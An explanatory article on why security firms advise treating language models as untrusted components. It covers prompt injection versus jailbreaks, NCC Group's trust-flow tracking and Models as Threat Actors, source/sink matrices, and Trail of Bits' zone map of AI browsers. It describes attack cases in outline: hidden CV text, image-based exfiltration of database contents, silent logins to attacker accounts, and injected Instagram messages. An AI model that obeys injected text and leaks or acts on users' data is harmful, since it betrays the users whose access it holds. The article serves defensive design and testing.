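# Why security consultancies treat the language model as an untrusted component

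## What does it mean to treat a language model as untrusted?

A large language model is a program that receives text and predicts, piece by piece, what should come next. Software companies build these models into email clients, help desks, recruitment systems and programming tools, where ordinary code acts on what the model writes. Security consultancies, which companies hire to look for weaknesses in their software, have tested many of these products. Several, including NCC Group, Kudelski Security, Reversec and Trail of Bits, advise their clients to treat the model as an untrusted component, meaning that the rest of the software should stay safe even when an attacker has chosen the model's output.

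Security consultancies advise developers to treat a language model as untrusted even though they picked it, pay for it and wrote its instructions, because those instructions are only part of what the model receives.

### How an application uses a model

In *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*, Hamiel (2023), a research director at Kudelski Security, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot which vehicle the Ford Motor Company first produced, and then asks how many the company sold. He points out that the second question can't be understood without the first, and that the interface he describes keeps no record of the first. The application therefore has to store the history and send the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the first question, the model's first answer and the new question.

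Developers call everything the model receives for one response its context window. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic, the window includes the system prompt, every message, any documents, the results of earlier actions and the descriptions of available tools, and for some models it can hold up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words). *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, describes a conversation as one growing document to which the user and the model take turns adding text.

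In retrieval, the application fetches material that seems relevant and puts it into the context window before the model answers. OpenAI lists keyword search, structured database queries and search by meaning as ways to fetch it. A shop's chatbot might retrieve the shop's own returns policy and a page of product reviews that anybody could have written, and the model receives both as text.

With tool calls, the model's output can set other software in motion. OpenAI's *Function calling* works through a question about the weather in Paris:

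1. The application sends the model the question, together with a description of a weather tool.
2. The model replies with structured text that names the tool and gives Paris as the location.
3. The application's own code looks up the weather.
4. The application sends the model everything so far, plus the result.
5. The model writes a sentence for the user.

Even the tool descriptions reach the model as text, because OpenAI inserts them into the system message.

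The model in this example only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a request, and other code carries it out. For most tools, that code belongs to the application's developer, who can check the request first. Anthropic's servers run certain other tools, such as web search, and usually feed the results back to the model before the developer's code sees any response. Text from a stranger's web page can then enter the context window before the application can inspect it.

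An agent runs a model in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model outputs another call or stops. Each result affects the model's next output. Users often do not know how much an agent reads. According to *Agentic AI and Security*, coding assistants read a project's source code and configuration files, usually without telling the user.

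### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Programmers met a similar problem with databases decades ago, called SQL injection. Most applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A careless developer builds a command by inserting a customer's input directly into its text. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a name field, the database may run it as part of the command, letting the attacker read or change other people's records.

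Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the command with a placeholder in it and sends the customer's name separately as the value. The database works out what to do from the command alone, so nothing in the value can become a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults.

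A language model does not separate instructions from data. David C writes that inside the model there is only ever the next token. The developer's instructions and a customer's review go through the same calculation, and the model predicts a continuation of the whole. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* traces this to the models' original purpose, which was to extend passages of text. The ability to follow instructions emerged as a useful by-product. On that view, a developer's instruction can influence the model's output but can't guarantee it.

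Developers can label each piece of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give some labels more weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how text sounds than by its label, so the labels are not a firm boundary. Other developers mark off untrusted text with punctuation or ask the model to disregard instructions inside it. Hamiel calls this begging the application to behave and says flatly that it does not work. David C is more favourable, citing Microsoft's finding that marking data as data makes an attack harder. They are using different standards, since marking can usefully reduce the number of successful attacks without giving anything like the guarantee of a parameterised query.

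Some researchers want to build the distinction between instructions and documents into the model. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, and uses the same list whether the token is in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the lists for document tokens. It takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by a right angle, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The two kinds of text are then represented differently from the model's first layer onwards. The researchers fine-tuned several small models with this change, using no examples of attacks, and compared them with ordinary versions that had only special markers and a written explanation of which text was which.

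The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45% to 36% on another. This is a substantial gain for such a small change, but a database that ran an attacker's commands 36% of the time would be unusable. The method also requires the application to identify in advance which text is data. An email client can do this for incoming mail, but a general chatbot often cannot, because its users paste in documents and requests together.

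How long prompt injection will remain a weakness is a matter of judgement. Hamiel wrote in 2023 that it was here to stay, while David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as SQL injection. On either view, a developer shipping a product today has to plan for it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) credits the discovery to the company Preamble, which reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. The developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection later that year because in both cases an application joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix as clean as the one for SQL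 injection.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his articles, Willison (2025) describes a translation service built from a one-sentence instruction to translate text into French. A user can submit text that makes it write a pirate poem in Spanish instead. This harms nobody, because it affects only the user's own translation.

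Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content, such as a web page or an email, whose author may have no access to the application. David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV, the system passes the CV to the model, and the model approves the candidate for interview, though the recruiter has done nothing unusual. NCC Group prefers the name cross-user prompt injection, which highlights the danger that one person's text takes effect in another person's session, with that other person's access.

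In a toy example from Hamiel, an application gives a model three texts and asks it to answer True or False for whether each contains the word "attack". The correct answers are False, True and True. One of the texts also contains an injected instruction, and the model answers False, True and False.

The wrong answer is in a valid format, so a format check would pass it. The code that receives it accepts either True or False and cannot distinguish this False from a correct one. An ordinary text search would have found the word every time, regardless of what else the document contained.

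The example, from May 2023, shows how an early model could fail. Hamiel does not name the model, though the other code in his article calls GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. One run on three texts is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a current model might well get all three right. But when a model is used to inspect a text, the text can still influence the model's output.

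A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A user can jailbreak a chatbot without a third party, for example by coaxing it into giving dangerous chemical instructions. Prompt injection, by contrast, concerns whose instructions the model follows. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joined trusted and untrusted text.

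The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when a company buys protection. Willison imagines an assistant that can search and send its owner's email. A stranger's message gets it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger. A jailbreak filter learns to recognise forbidden subjects, and this request contains none. It is an everyday office task that is wrong only because of who asked for it. Willison argued in 2024 that the usual damage from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he then considered the worst case, help in committing a crime, theoretical. That estimate will date as models become more capable, whereas the damage from an injection depends on what the application lets the model access.

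Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Some chat products enforce their content rules through the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt can also serve as a jailbreak. Jailbreaking techniques can defeat a second model set up to detect injections. People use the terms differently, too. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A product sold as "prompt injection protection" may therefore address either problem, or only part of one.

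### Assuming that the attacker writes the output

A designer who treats a language model as untrusted assumes that an injection has succeeded and that the model's output could be anything an attacker wants, then asks what that output can affect. NCC Group puts the assumption most strongly, saying developers should regard any model that receives input an attacker might control as an agent of that attacker. David C measures the potential harm by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. Neither claims that models are malicious or that most attacks work. In Hamiel's toy example, the attacker controls only a single True or False answer. With the same model and text, the injection hardly matters if that answer only colours a spreadsheet cell, but it is serious if the answer decides which documents skip a security review.

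Treating a model as untrusted draws on an older idea from computer security, the trust boundary. Architects divide a system into zones, each containing things they trust equally, and a trust boundary is the line that data crosses between two zones. An online shop has one between the customer's browser and its own server. Customers can alter anything their browser sends, so a sensible server ignores any price that arrives with an order and looks up the price itself. NCC Group recommends the same approach with models. If a model can change account settings, the server should work out which account belongs to the current user rather than accept an account number from the model. Many developers treat the model as part of their own trusted code, but it deserves no more trust than the least trusted text it has received.

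Least privilege means giving each component only the access its current task needs. A program that compiles a weekly sales report only needs to read the sales database, so an administrator gives it a read-only login. If the program has a bug or someone steals the login, that can expose the figures but not change them. *Agentic AI and Security* makes the same recommendation for the access tokens that developers give to agents.

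A confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a company's backup service might be able to read every file on a server and copy whichever file an employee names. If an employee who cannot open the payroll file asks for a copy, the service uses its own valid permissions to provide one. Its developer can fix this by having the service check the employee's permissions before it copies anything.

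David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, and that this flaw has no equivalent fix. The backup service can check permissions because it can identify who is asking. But when a model's context window contains both its owner's request and a stranger's email, and the model emits a tool call to forward a document, nothing in the call reliably records which of the two prompted it. He would therefore put the main protection in ordinary code that limits what the system can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he doubts that it is a good use for a language model.

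## Which security firms give this advice, and how do their versions differ?

In May 2023, Hamiel set out a method for Kudelski Security called Refrain, Restrict, Trap. Its first step is to leave the language model out, which David C also suggested for some systems in December 2025. NCC Group published a longer analysis in February 2024, followed by two sequels and a conference talk. Reversec published its version in August 2025, and Trail of Bits in early 2026.

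The firms all tell developers to limit what a model can do, because nobody can make one resist attacks reliably. They disagree about which models to distrust and how much help to expect from guardrails, which are filters, instructions or second models meant to catch bad inputs and outputs.

### Refrain, Restrict, Trap

Hamiel was writing as OpenAI and others began connecting chatbots to outside services. Some people had already given a model access to their money and told it to make more, with results he calls laughable. His method is for developers who want to add a model to an application. They should first work out who might attack the application and what an attacker would gain.

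Refraining means leaving the model out of the whole application or some of its functions. Hamiel advises developers to ask what harm a failure or a manipulated answer would do, what the model makes newly possible, and which tasks it does better than the alternatives. Developers who still want a model should split the work into steps and use it only for those that need it. Converting data between formats, for example, belongs in ordinary code. Refraining altogether is the only measure he describes as a complete guarantee against prompt injection.

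Restricting means limiting the harm that a manipulated model can do. Hamiel first considers how many people one run of the model can affect. An injection that deletes the whole company's email is far worse than one that deletes a single employee's, so the application should run the model with limited permissions and on behalf of one person. If the model must have administrator-level access, a human should approve any command that could be devastating. Developers should also isolate applications from each other so that an injection in one can't reach another's data.

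Hamiel advises keeping untrusted text out where possible, though he warns that developers often fail to recognise it. An attacker can plant text in a log file or another application as well as on a web page. He also tells developers to avoid systems in which a model can start other agents or act without human intervention. This advice has dated more than the rest, since later consultants have had to explain how to contain agents their clients had already decided to build.

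Trapping means having ordinary code apply rules to the text that goes into and comes out of the model. A rule might remove certain passages or cap the length of an answer. Hamiel puts this step last and has modest hopes for it. He points out that developers have long struggled to write such rules for predictable software, and a model is much less predictable. Strict rules also annoy users, who may abandon the product. He thinks trapping suits features with a narrow purpose, and suggests NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such controls, as a starting point.

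Hamiel excludes three problems from the method: jailbreaks (getting past a hosted model's guardrails), output the developers did not intend, and misinformation. He wants to prevent injected text from exposing private data or losing somebody money. A shop could therefore follow all three steps and still have a chatbot that insults customers or invents a returns policy.

The most serious omission in Hamiel's method is misinformation. For a tool that only writes summaries, a false summary is the main damage an attacker can do, and restricting the tool's access to other systems won't prevent it. Hamiel presents the method as a starting point to get developers thinking about design, and doesn't claim it is comprehensive.

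### From every model to the text a model has read

David Brauchler, who leads NCC Group's AI security practice, distrusts models more broadly. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), he argued that architects should count language models among a system's potential attackers and deny them anything they would deny an attacker. His method, Models as Threat Actors, involves considering what would happen if an attacker replaced each model. He was most concerned about models that handle untrusted data, but he wrote that, because the field is immature, the restriction should apply to "any model at all".

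One of Brauchler's examples shows how treating the model as untrusted protects against ordinary error as well as attack. A factory uses a model to decide when conditions have become dangerous enough to stop production. The model might malfunction and miss a real danger, so Brauchler recommends separate safety checks that can halt the machinery regardless of the model's output.

In the paper, Brauchler would use guardrails only as an extra layer. He considers canaries, which are marker values that the model should include in every response, so that a missing one suggests something has changed its behaviour. He also considers watchdog models, which monitor another model's inputs and outputs. He thinks such controls raise many false alarms and that a determined attacker can get past all of them.

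In its first sequel, on design principles, NCC Group tied a model's trust level to the contents of its context window. A model deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in that window, so its trustworthiness can change within a conversation. For example, a shopping assistant may at first have seen only its developer's instructions and a customer's request. Once it reads public product reviews, the application should trust it no more than an anonymous reviewer and withdraw any function that a reviewer shouldn't control. A second model that then reads the assistant's summary should get the same low level of trust.

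The other sequel, Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, applies this principle to the design of whole applications. Brauchler states that there is no secure way to show a model untrusted data and also trust its output. He would have one instance of a model carry out sensitive operations for the user and give the reviews to another instance without those powers. NCC Group's website dates the article 1 January 2020, which must be a mistake, because it cites the design-principles article, a sequel to the February 2024 paper.

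Brauchler had sketched this kind of split in 2024, but the emphasis changed. The original rule was that a developer should be wary of giving privileges to any model, whereas the later rule allows a model to use its user's privileges as long as no attacker's text can reach it. The later rule is much more practical for a company that wants an assistant to do things, but it makes safety depend on knowing where every piece of text came from. Brauchler acknowledges that if an attacker slips text into the trusted instance, the design gives no more protection than a single model with access to everything.

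Brauchler (2025) gave both versions of the advice in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He told designers to imagine attackers in place of all their models or, for more precision, in place of those that receive untrusted data. He warned in his slides that every guardrail "can and will be bypassed". He compared guardrails to web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, and imagined a history in which the web's builders invented the firewall in 1991 and relied on it as their main defence.

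NCC Group advertised the talk more boldly. In the abstract, Brauchler calls eliminating prompt injection a lost cause, then promises designs that "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks". The two statements are compatible only if an injection can still fool the model but can no longer do harm. Even that claim is too strong, because he concedes in the architectures article that a malicious review could still produce an incorrect summary.

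Most of NCC Group's published argument comes from Brauchler, but the company has since adopted it. In its *Annual Cyber Security Research Report 2025* (2025), Andy Davis, the firm's global research director, writes that traditional guardrails are insufficient for agents and that secure deployment depends on architecture, trust boundaries and keeping data separate from instructions.

### Working code and browser tests

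Reversec's advice, also from August 2025, is mainly practical. Its article accompanies ReversecLabs' *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns*, a set of small demonstration programs. Each program implements one of the six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025). The designs limit how far untrusted text can steer an agent while still letting it do useful work. Reversec regards guardrails as one layer of defence and puts more confidence in an application's structure, which a developer can inspect.

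Trail of Bits drew its advice from attacks on AI web browsers, in which an assistant can read pages and act on the user's behalf. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) attributes the flaws the firm found in several products to poor separation between the assistant and the user's accounts. Browsers already have a rule, the same-origin policy, that stops one website's code from reading another site's data, and Trail of Bits recommends extending it to the assistant. The firm doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate with it on disclosure.

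Trail of Bits' February post, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), names the client as Perplexity, an AI company that hired the firm to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits was demonstrating attacks by April 2025, four months before the Black Hat talk, so the order of publication doesn't show which firm reached the idea first.

Trail of Bits ends the Comet post with five recommendations for companies that build AI into their products:

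1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Treat the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different checks for each.
3. Build a library of prompt injection techniques and test the product against it regularly.
4. Give an agent only the permissions its main function needs, then check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, clean and monitor the AI system's input as for any other untrusted input.

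This advice puts more emphasis on regular attack testing than the other firms' advice does. Hamiel asks developers to think about likely attackers but does not set out a testing programme. Brauchler also wants testing, but would first give the testers the design documents and access to someone who knows the system. Models respond slowly and inconsistently, so interviewing the architect can sometimes settle a question with less effort than an attack.

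### Where the firms disagree

| Guidance | What it treats as untrusted | Role of guardrails | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiel, Kudelski Security, 2023 | Any model, as an unreliable component, and text from outside | Last of three steps; hard to get right | Developers |
| Brauchler, NCC Group, 2024 | Every model, especially one that handles untrusted data | Extra layer, never the main defence | Architects, with a section for testers |
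| NCC Group, design principles, undated | A model that has read untrusted data | Supplementary, like a web application firewall | Developers and architects |
| Brauchler, NCC Group, 2025 | Every model or, more precisely, one that receives untrusted data | Extra layer; attackers will get past it | Designers and testers |
| ReversecLabs, 2025 | An agent exposed to prompt injection | One layer among several | Developers |
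| Trail of Bits, 2026 | Outside content, and an assistant that has read it | Worth adding, though attackers can usually get around them | Developers, who should also test |

Whether to distrust every model or only those that have read outside text matters most when a model sees only trusted text. For example, an assistant might read a company's own stock records and order replacements. Under NCC Group's later rule, it may place orders because no outsider can write to those records. A designer who distrusts every model would also cap the size of an order, in case the assistant makes a mistake or somebody was wrong about who can edit the records. The cap has few drawbacks, and NCC Group recommends independent safeguards wherever a model's error could injure someone. Distrusting every model therefore seems the safer default when a wrong action would be expensive.

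The firms disagree less about guardrails than their language suggests. Trail of Bits recommends NeMo Guardrails, as Hamiel does, but the same post reports that attackers can usually circumvent guardrails. It values such toolkits for more than filtering, since they can also ask the user to confirm lasting changes and keep login details away from the model. NVIDIA, which makes the toolkit, has an internal team that attacks AI systems. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, that team finds that attackers routinely subvert guardrails written as prompts and models that judge other models.

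The firms differ more seriously over whether a developer can make untrusted text safe before a model reads it. Trail of Bits includes "sanitization" among its recommended controls. Brauchler says nobody can sanitise natural language, and Hamiel explains that an injection may contain no suspicious characters for a filter to remove. Code can strip hidden text or enforce a length limit, but it can't verify that an ordinary-looking paragraph is harmless. Brauchler would instead pass on something that can't carry an instruction, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. A developer who followed the Trail of Bits recommendation alone might expect too much of filtering, although the same post warns against relying on content filters to stop determined attackers.

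The firms also differ on which failures count as security problems. In one test, Trail of Bits got a browser assistant to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, which the firm counts as a successful attack. Hamiel's method excludes misinformation, and NCC Group accepts the possibility of false summaries in its designs in order to prevent unauthorized purchases.

### Advice from other firms

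Other companies have published similar warnings. Claranet's February 2026 slides, *Hacking LLM Applications*, tell testers to attack the systems connected to a model as well as the model itself. In April 2026 the German consultancy cirosec reported in *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* that even security-conscious clients underestimate the risks of assistants that fetch documents or customer records. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* warns that every source an application adds to the context window could contain an injection.

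The idea has spread beyond consultancies. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a Black Hat talk from NVIDIA's internal team, Lynch (2025) told developers that attackers may be able to control the model driving an agent, and advised them to choose the agent's tools with that in mind. The security vendor Sophos focuses on limiting damage in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, but adds that companies have had trials fail because they restricted their agents so heavily that the agents became useless.

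Deloitte's *Securing large language models* also calls for security by design, but its list of technical controls starts with a system prompt that instructs the model to reject attempts to override it, followed by filters on input and output. Hamiel dismissed such instructions in 2023 as begging. Deloitte treats the prompt as one layer among several, but a client who follows the list in order will start with the measures that the specialist firms trust least.

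### OWASP and the National Cyber Security Centre

Much of the firms' shared vocabulary comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its list for language-model applications has an entry for improper output handling, which covers software that passes on a model's output without adequate checks. Brauchler likewise asks developers to validate output as they would anything from an untrusted system.

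Another entry covers excessive agency, which OWASP defines broadly as giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. NCC Group uses the term more narrowly, for a model that can use privileges that its user, or anyone whose text it has read, does not have. For example, a shopping assistant that can delete its user's account has excessive agency in OWASP's sense from the start, because finding products doesn't require that power. Under NCC Group's definition, it has excessive agency once it reads a review by a stranger, who has no right to delete the account.

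In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents. Okta, which sells identity software, reports that the list includes attackers hijacking an agent's goal and misusing its tools. At Black Hat in August 2026, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity said that people in his field now speak of "least agency" instead of "least privilege", according to SC Media's *AI isn't the problem, we are*.

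Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published a very similar argument. In it, David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is almost the same as NCC Group's rule about the least trusted source. He also recommends the paper behind Reversec's demonstrations and warns readers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

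His article is a blog post by one of the centre's technical directors, so it carries official weight but is not binding. He links its recommendations to a European standard, ETSI TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. He also emphasizes monitoring more than most of the consultancies do. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so a developer who logs failed tool calls may notice the attack before it succeeds.

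## How do testers map where untrusted text can go?

NCC Group's rule is that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text it has read. To apply this rule, a tester has to know what each model in a product reads, including text from outsiders that may pass through several databases and models before it does any damage. NCC Group and Trail of Bits have both published ways to trace that text's route on paper before anyone attacks the product.

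### How distrust spreads

A model's trustworthiness can change from one response to the next, but developers are used to software that keeps the permissions they gave it. An administrator doesn't turn into a hacking group overnight, as Brauchler told the podcaster Joe South in *Your AI is not as secure as you think it is*.

The rule gives a model the lowest trust score of any text it reads. Suppose a shop scores its developers' instructions 3, a customer's request 2 and public reviews 0. A model that reads all three scores min(3, 2, 0) = 0, even if only one line in thousands comes from a review.

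A tester also has to ask which functions the author of the least trusted text could use, because two customers can rank equally on a single trust scale and still have no right to access each other's accounts.

A model's output can remain untrustworthy after the untrusted text that influenced it has left the context window. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant to summarise the reviews of a kettle, and one review contains an injection. The model may repeat the attacker's instruction in its summary. The application adds the summary to the conversation history, which it sends back to the model when the customer next asks to order a kettle. The reviews are no longer in the context window, but the attacker's instruction is still there in the assistant's own summary. NCC Group concludes that an application must permanently hide such output from any model it trusts with sensitive operations.

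A second model that reads the summary is in the same position. Under the heading "Pollution Flows Downstream", Brauchler's slides include watchdog models and a step that converts text to JSON, a common format for structured data. Converting the text doesn't change who wrote it, and a watchdog model has to read the text to check it. At Black Hat in 2025, Lynch, of NVIDIA, warned that once an adversary can get data into an agent, "nothing downstream can be trusted", according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*.

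This is deliberately pessimistic. Most reviews contain no injection and most summaries of them are harmless, but a tester can't tell from a summary whether an injection altered it. So trust can fall but not rise during a conversation, unless the application removes the suspect text or starts again with an empty context window.

Brauchler calls this way of following data "trust flow tracking". He told CSO, a publication for security executives, that it means tracking both where data moves in an application and how much trust goes with it. He also described a failure in which NCC Group's testers extracted passwords from a customer's AI system. The customer had connected the system to the whole organisation's data without labelling how far to trust each part or setting permissions to limit what each user could retrieve.

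A useful map records who could have written each piece of data and who may read it. For a kettle review, testers only need to know who could have written it. They need to know who may read a file of passwords, even if no outsider has ever touched the file.

### Putting an attacker in the model's place

In trust flow tracking, the tester follows an outsider's text into the system. In Models as Threat Actors (MATA), the tester assumes the text has already reached the model and works out what the model could then do.

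Brauchler introduced the method in 2024 with a simple application. A server holds protected data behind an internal interface. Two components can call that interface: a language model, and the public part of the application, which controls what each user may see. Users type into the public part, which passes their text to the model. Applied to this design, the method runs roughly as follows:

1. Draw the components and every connection between them.
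2. Cross out the model and write in an attacker who has all the model's connections and permissions.
3. List what that attacker could read, change or send.
4. Strike off anything an outsider could already do without the model.

The remaining items are the damage the design permits. In one of Brauchler's scenarios, the model compares financial records, so it can read several users' records at once, although the public part blocks that access. The attacker on the diagram can therefore read all of them. The tester has found this without sending the model any prompts, and the finding holds however well the current model resists injection. Brauchler concludes more generally that developers should protect any internal interface a model can call as though it were open to the public.

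The narrower version in Brauchler's 2025 slides replaces only the models that receive untrusted data, so the tester needs the trust-flow map first. His advice to CSO combines the two versions in sequence. A team replaces every model, marks each place where the attacker gains access to something new, and then ensures that no untrusted data can reach the model there.

The wide version also covers plain malfunction, as in the factory that needs separate safety checks, and attacks that never pass through the context window. Brauchler's 2024 paper describes attackers who tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until a particular input triggers it, and model files that run hostile code when a program loads them. A tester who replaces only the models that read untrusted text would skip a compromised model that reads only the company's own records.

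But the wide version flags almost every useful assistant, since anything that can send its owner's email would be dangerous in an attacker's hands. A company with twenty such assistants could not use it to decide which to fix first. The narrow version gives a shorter list of models, all of which receive text from outsiders, but the list is only as reliable as the map used to produce it.

Both versions can understate the harm of false answers. Brauchler told CSO that a vulnerability exists if the imagined attacker can access something they normally couldn't. An attacker in place of the review summariser would gain no new access, but could still mislead somebody about a kettle. He told South that a real attacker has little interest in what the chatbot displays, unless the reader is running something like a nuclear plant. A team building a tool for doctors would have to deliberately add false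 answers to its list of harms.

### Sources and sinks

A source is any system whose output enters a model's context window, and a sink is any system that uses the model's output. Brauchler told South that a tester has found a vulnerability when an attacker controls the source but not the sink. The second condition rules out many false alarms, such as a user getting a chatbot to change their own nickname, which they could already do on the settings page.

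To find the dangerous pairs systematically, a tester can list the sources across the top of a grid and the sinks down the side, then write the possible harm in each cell. Half of the example on Brauchler's slide looks like this:

| Sink | Source: user profile | Source: account descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the user | N/A | Conversation poisoning |
| Formatted text (Markdown) in the interface | N/A | Conversation exfiltration |
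| Internal configuration writer | Excessive agency | Excessive agency |

The slide has only these labels, but Brauchler's definitions explain the reasoning behind them. In the cell where account descriptions meet formatted text, for example, a stranger controls the source, which is the description on their own account, and puts an injection in it. Another user asks the assistant a question, and the application retrieves that description to answer it. The model's reply then contains formatting that makes the user's browser send part of their private conversation to an outside server.

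The cell above it covers a milder harm, in which the same description can distort what the user reads. A test based only on access would miss this kind of harm. Both cells under "user profile" are marked N/A, presumably because users who tamper with their own profiles affect only their own conversations.

The bottom row differs because no ordinary user should be able to write the application's internal configuration. Even text from the user's own profile is dangerous if it can reach that configuration. The full matrix gives the same label, excessive agency, to the cell for this sink and the user's own conversation.

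Lee (2026), in *Ready. Fire!! Aim*, a talk for the consultancy IOActive, reports that in 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts, including a White House account, by asking Meta's AI support bot to change the email addresses on them. The source was the attacker's own chat, and the sink was a setting on someone else's account. A tester who looked only for hidden text in documents would have missed it. In Lee's other example, EchoLeak, the source was a single email from a stranger, which caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything.

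In a cell outside this extract, Brauchler marks the route from a document database to the configuration writer as N/A, which is puzzling because he treats the same documents as dangerous in the two rows above. Perhaps no model that reads documents can reach the configuration writer in his imagined application. If so, N/A has two meanings, "no route exists" and "users can harm only themselves". A team that copies the format should record which one it means, because a new feature could later open a route where none existed.

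The matrix also shows only one hop at a time, from a source to a sink. If an agent saves notes to a file and reads them the next day, the file is both a sink and a source. If untrusted text can reach the file's row, the tester has to treat the file's column as untrusted too.

Brauchler's favourite example shows how data can leak when a sink is missing from the list. He told South about an assistant that turned an administrator's questions into database queries. It could read the database but not change it, and it replied only to the administrator, so its developers thought it was safe. They had overlooked that the chat window could display images. A browser displays an image by requesting it from the server that holds it, and the request can carry data. NCC Group's testers planted text in a database entry. When the assistant read the entry, the administrator's browser sent other database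 contents, which the testers had no right to see, to an outside server.

The developers had assumed that data reaching the administrator's screen would go no further. Brauchler said his team had found similar flaws in a substantial fraction of the chatbot applications it tests, though he gave no figure. He also warned that blocking images is not enough, because other features can leak data too. He said developers should consider every way a malicious model could send data out or make unauthorised changes. If they can't close those routes, they have to keep untrusted text away from the model.

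### Trail of Bits' map of an AI browser

Trail of Bits maps a system's components and the connections between them using a method called TRAIL (Trail of Bits, 2025), which it also uses on software without AI, such as the program that installs packages on Arch Linux. The consultants draw a trust boundary wherever a security check controls a connection, or should. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. The consultants then identify who might misuse the connections, focusing on those that cross a boundary, and write a short scenario for each way an attacker could exploit a connection.

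For AI web browsers in general, Trail of Bits identifies four zones:

- The chat context holds the conversation history and the assistant's working state, along with the loop that runs it.
- Third-party servers usually include the one that runs the model. Data that goes there leaves the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, each of them a separate zone with its own private data.
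- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

The number of zones depends on the product and how finely the tester divides it. For its audit of Comet, Trail of Bits used two primary zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers.

Every tool that a browser gives its assistant moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes of violation:

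| Violation | Where data moves | A tool that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | One that fetches web pages or attaches PDFs |
| CTX_IN (context in) | Browsing origins to chat context | One that reads the user's online accounts or browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | Chat context to browsing origins | One that logs the user in to a site |
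| CTX_OUT (context out) | Chat context to external network | One that makes web requests |

When another company runs the model, a CTX_IN violation carries the data further still, through the chat context to that company's servers.

INJECTION alone can plant a false statement in a conversation. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, an assistant recommended a fictitious company that supposedly cut the cost of training AI a hundredfold. With CTX_OUT as well, the conversation can leak to an attacker, though it may contain nothing sensitive. If CTX_IN is also violated, the assistant can first fetch private data from a site where the user is logged in, so instructions on one website can make it steal data from another.

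The firm also combined INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN. A user asked for a summary of a page, and the assistant silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The user would believe the account was their own, and the attacker could see anything they entered there.

A reviewer who applies these classes to a browser's list of tools may find that one ordinary tool supplies every part of a theft. Fetching a web page brings in outside text. It can also bring in private pages in the browsers that Trail of Bits examined, because they attach the user's login cookies to the assistant's requests. Every request also sends data out. A reviewer who classed the tool only as "reads web pages" would miss the private pages and the outgoing data.

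Private data can also enter by routes that look harmless. In another test, the assistant ran a web search, and the search engine returned results tailored to the user that revealed their location.

The zones are coarser than NCC Group's rule in one respect. Trail of Bits treats each website as a single zone, both in this map and in the rule it proposes for limiting an assistant's requests, but a site such as Instagram mixes the user's private messages with text from strangers. The firm sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the assistant leaked contact names or fragments of messages. A boundary around Instagram would not have separated the hostile text from the private data, because both came from that site. Under NCC Group's rule, which classifies text by who wrote it, the message was untrusted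 when it arrived.

### Why testers ask for the design documents

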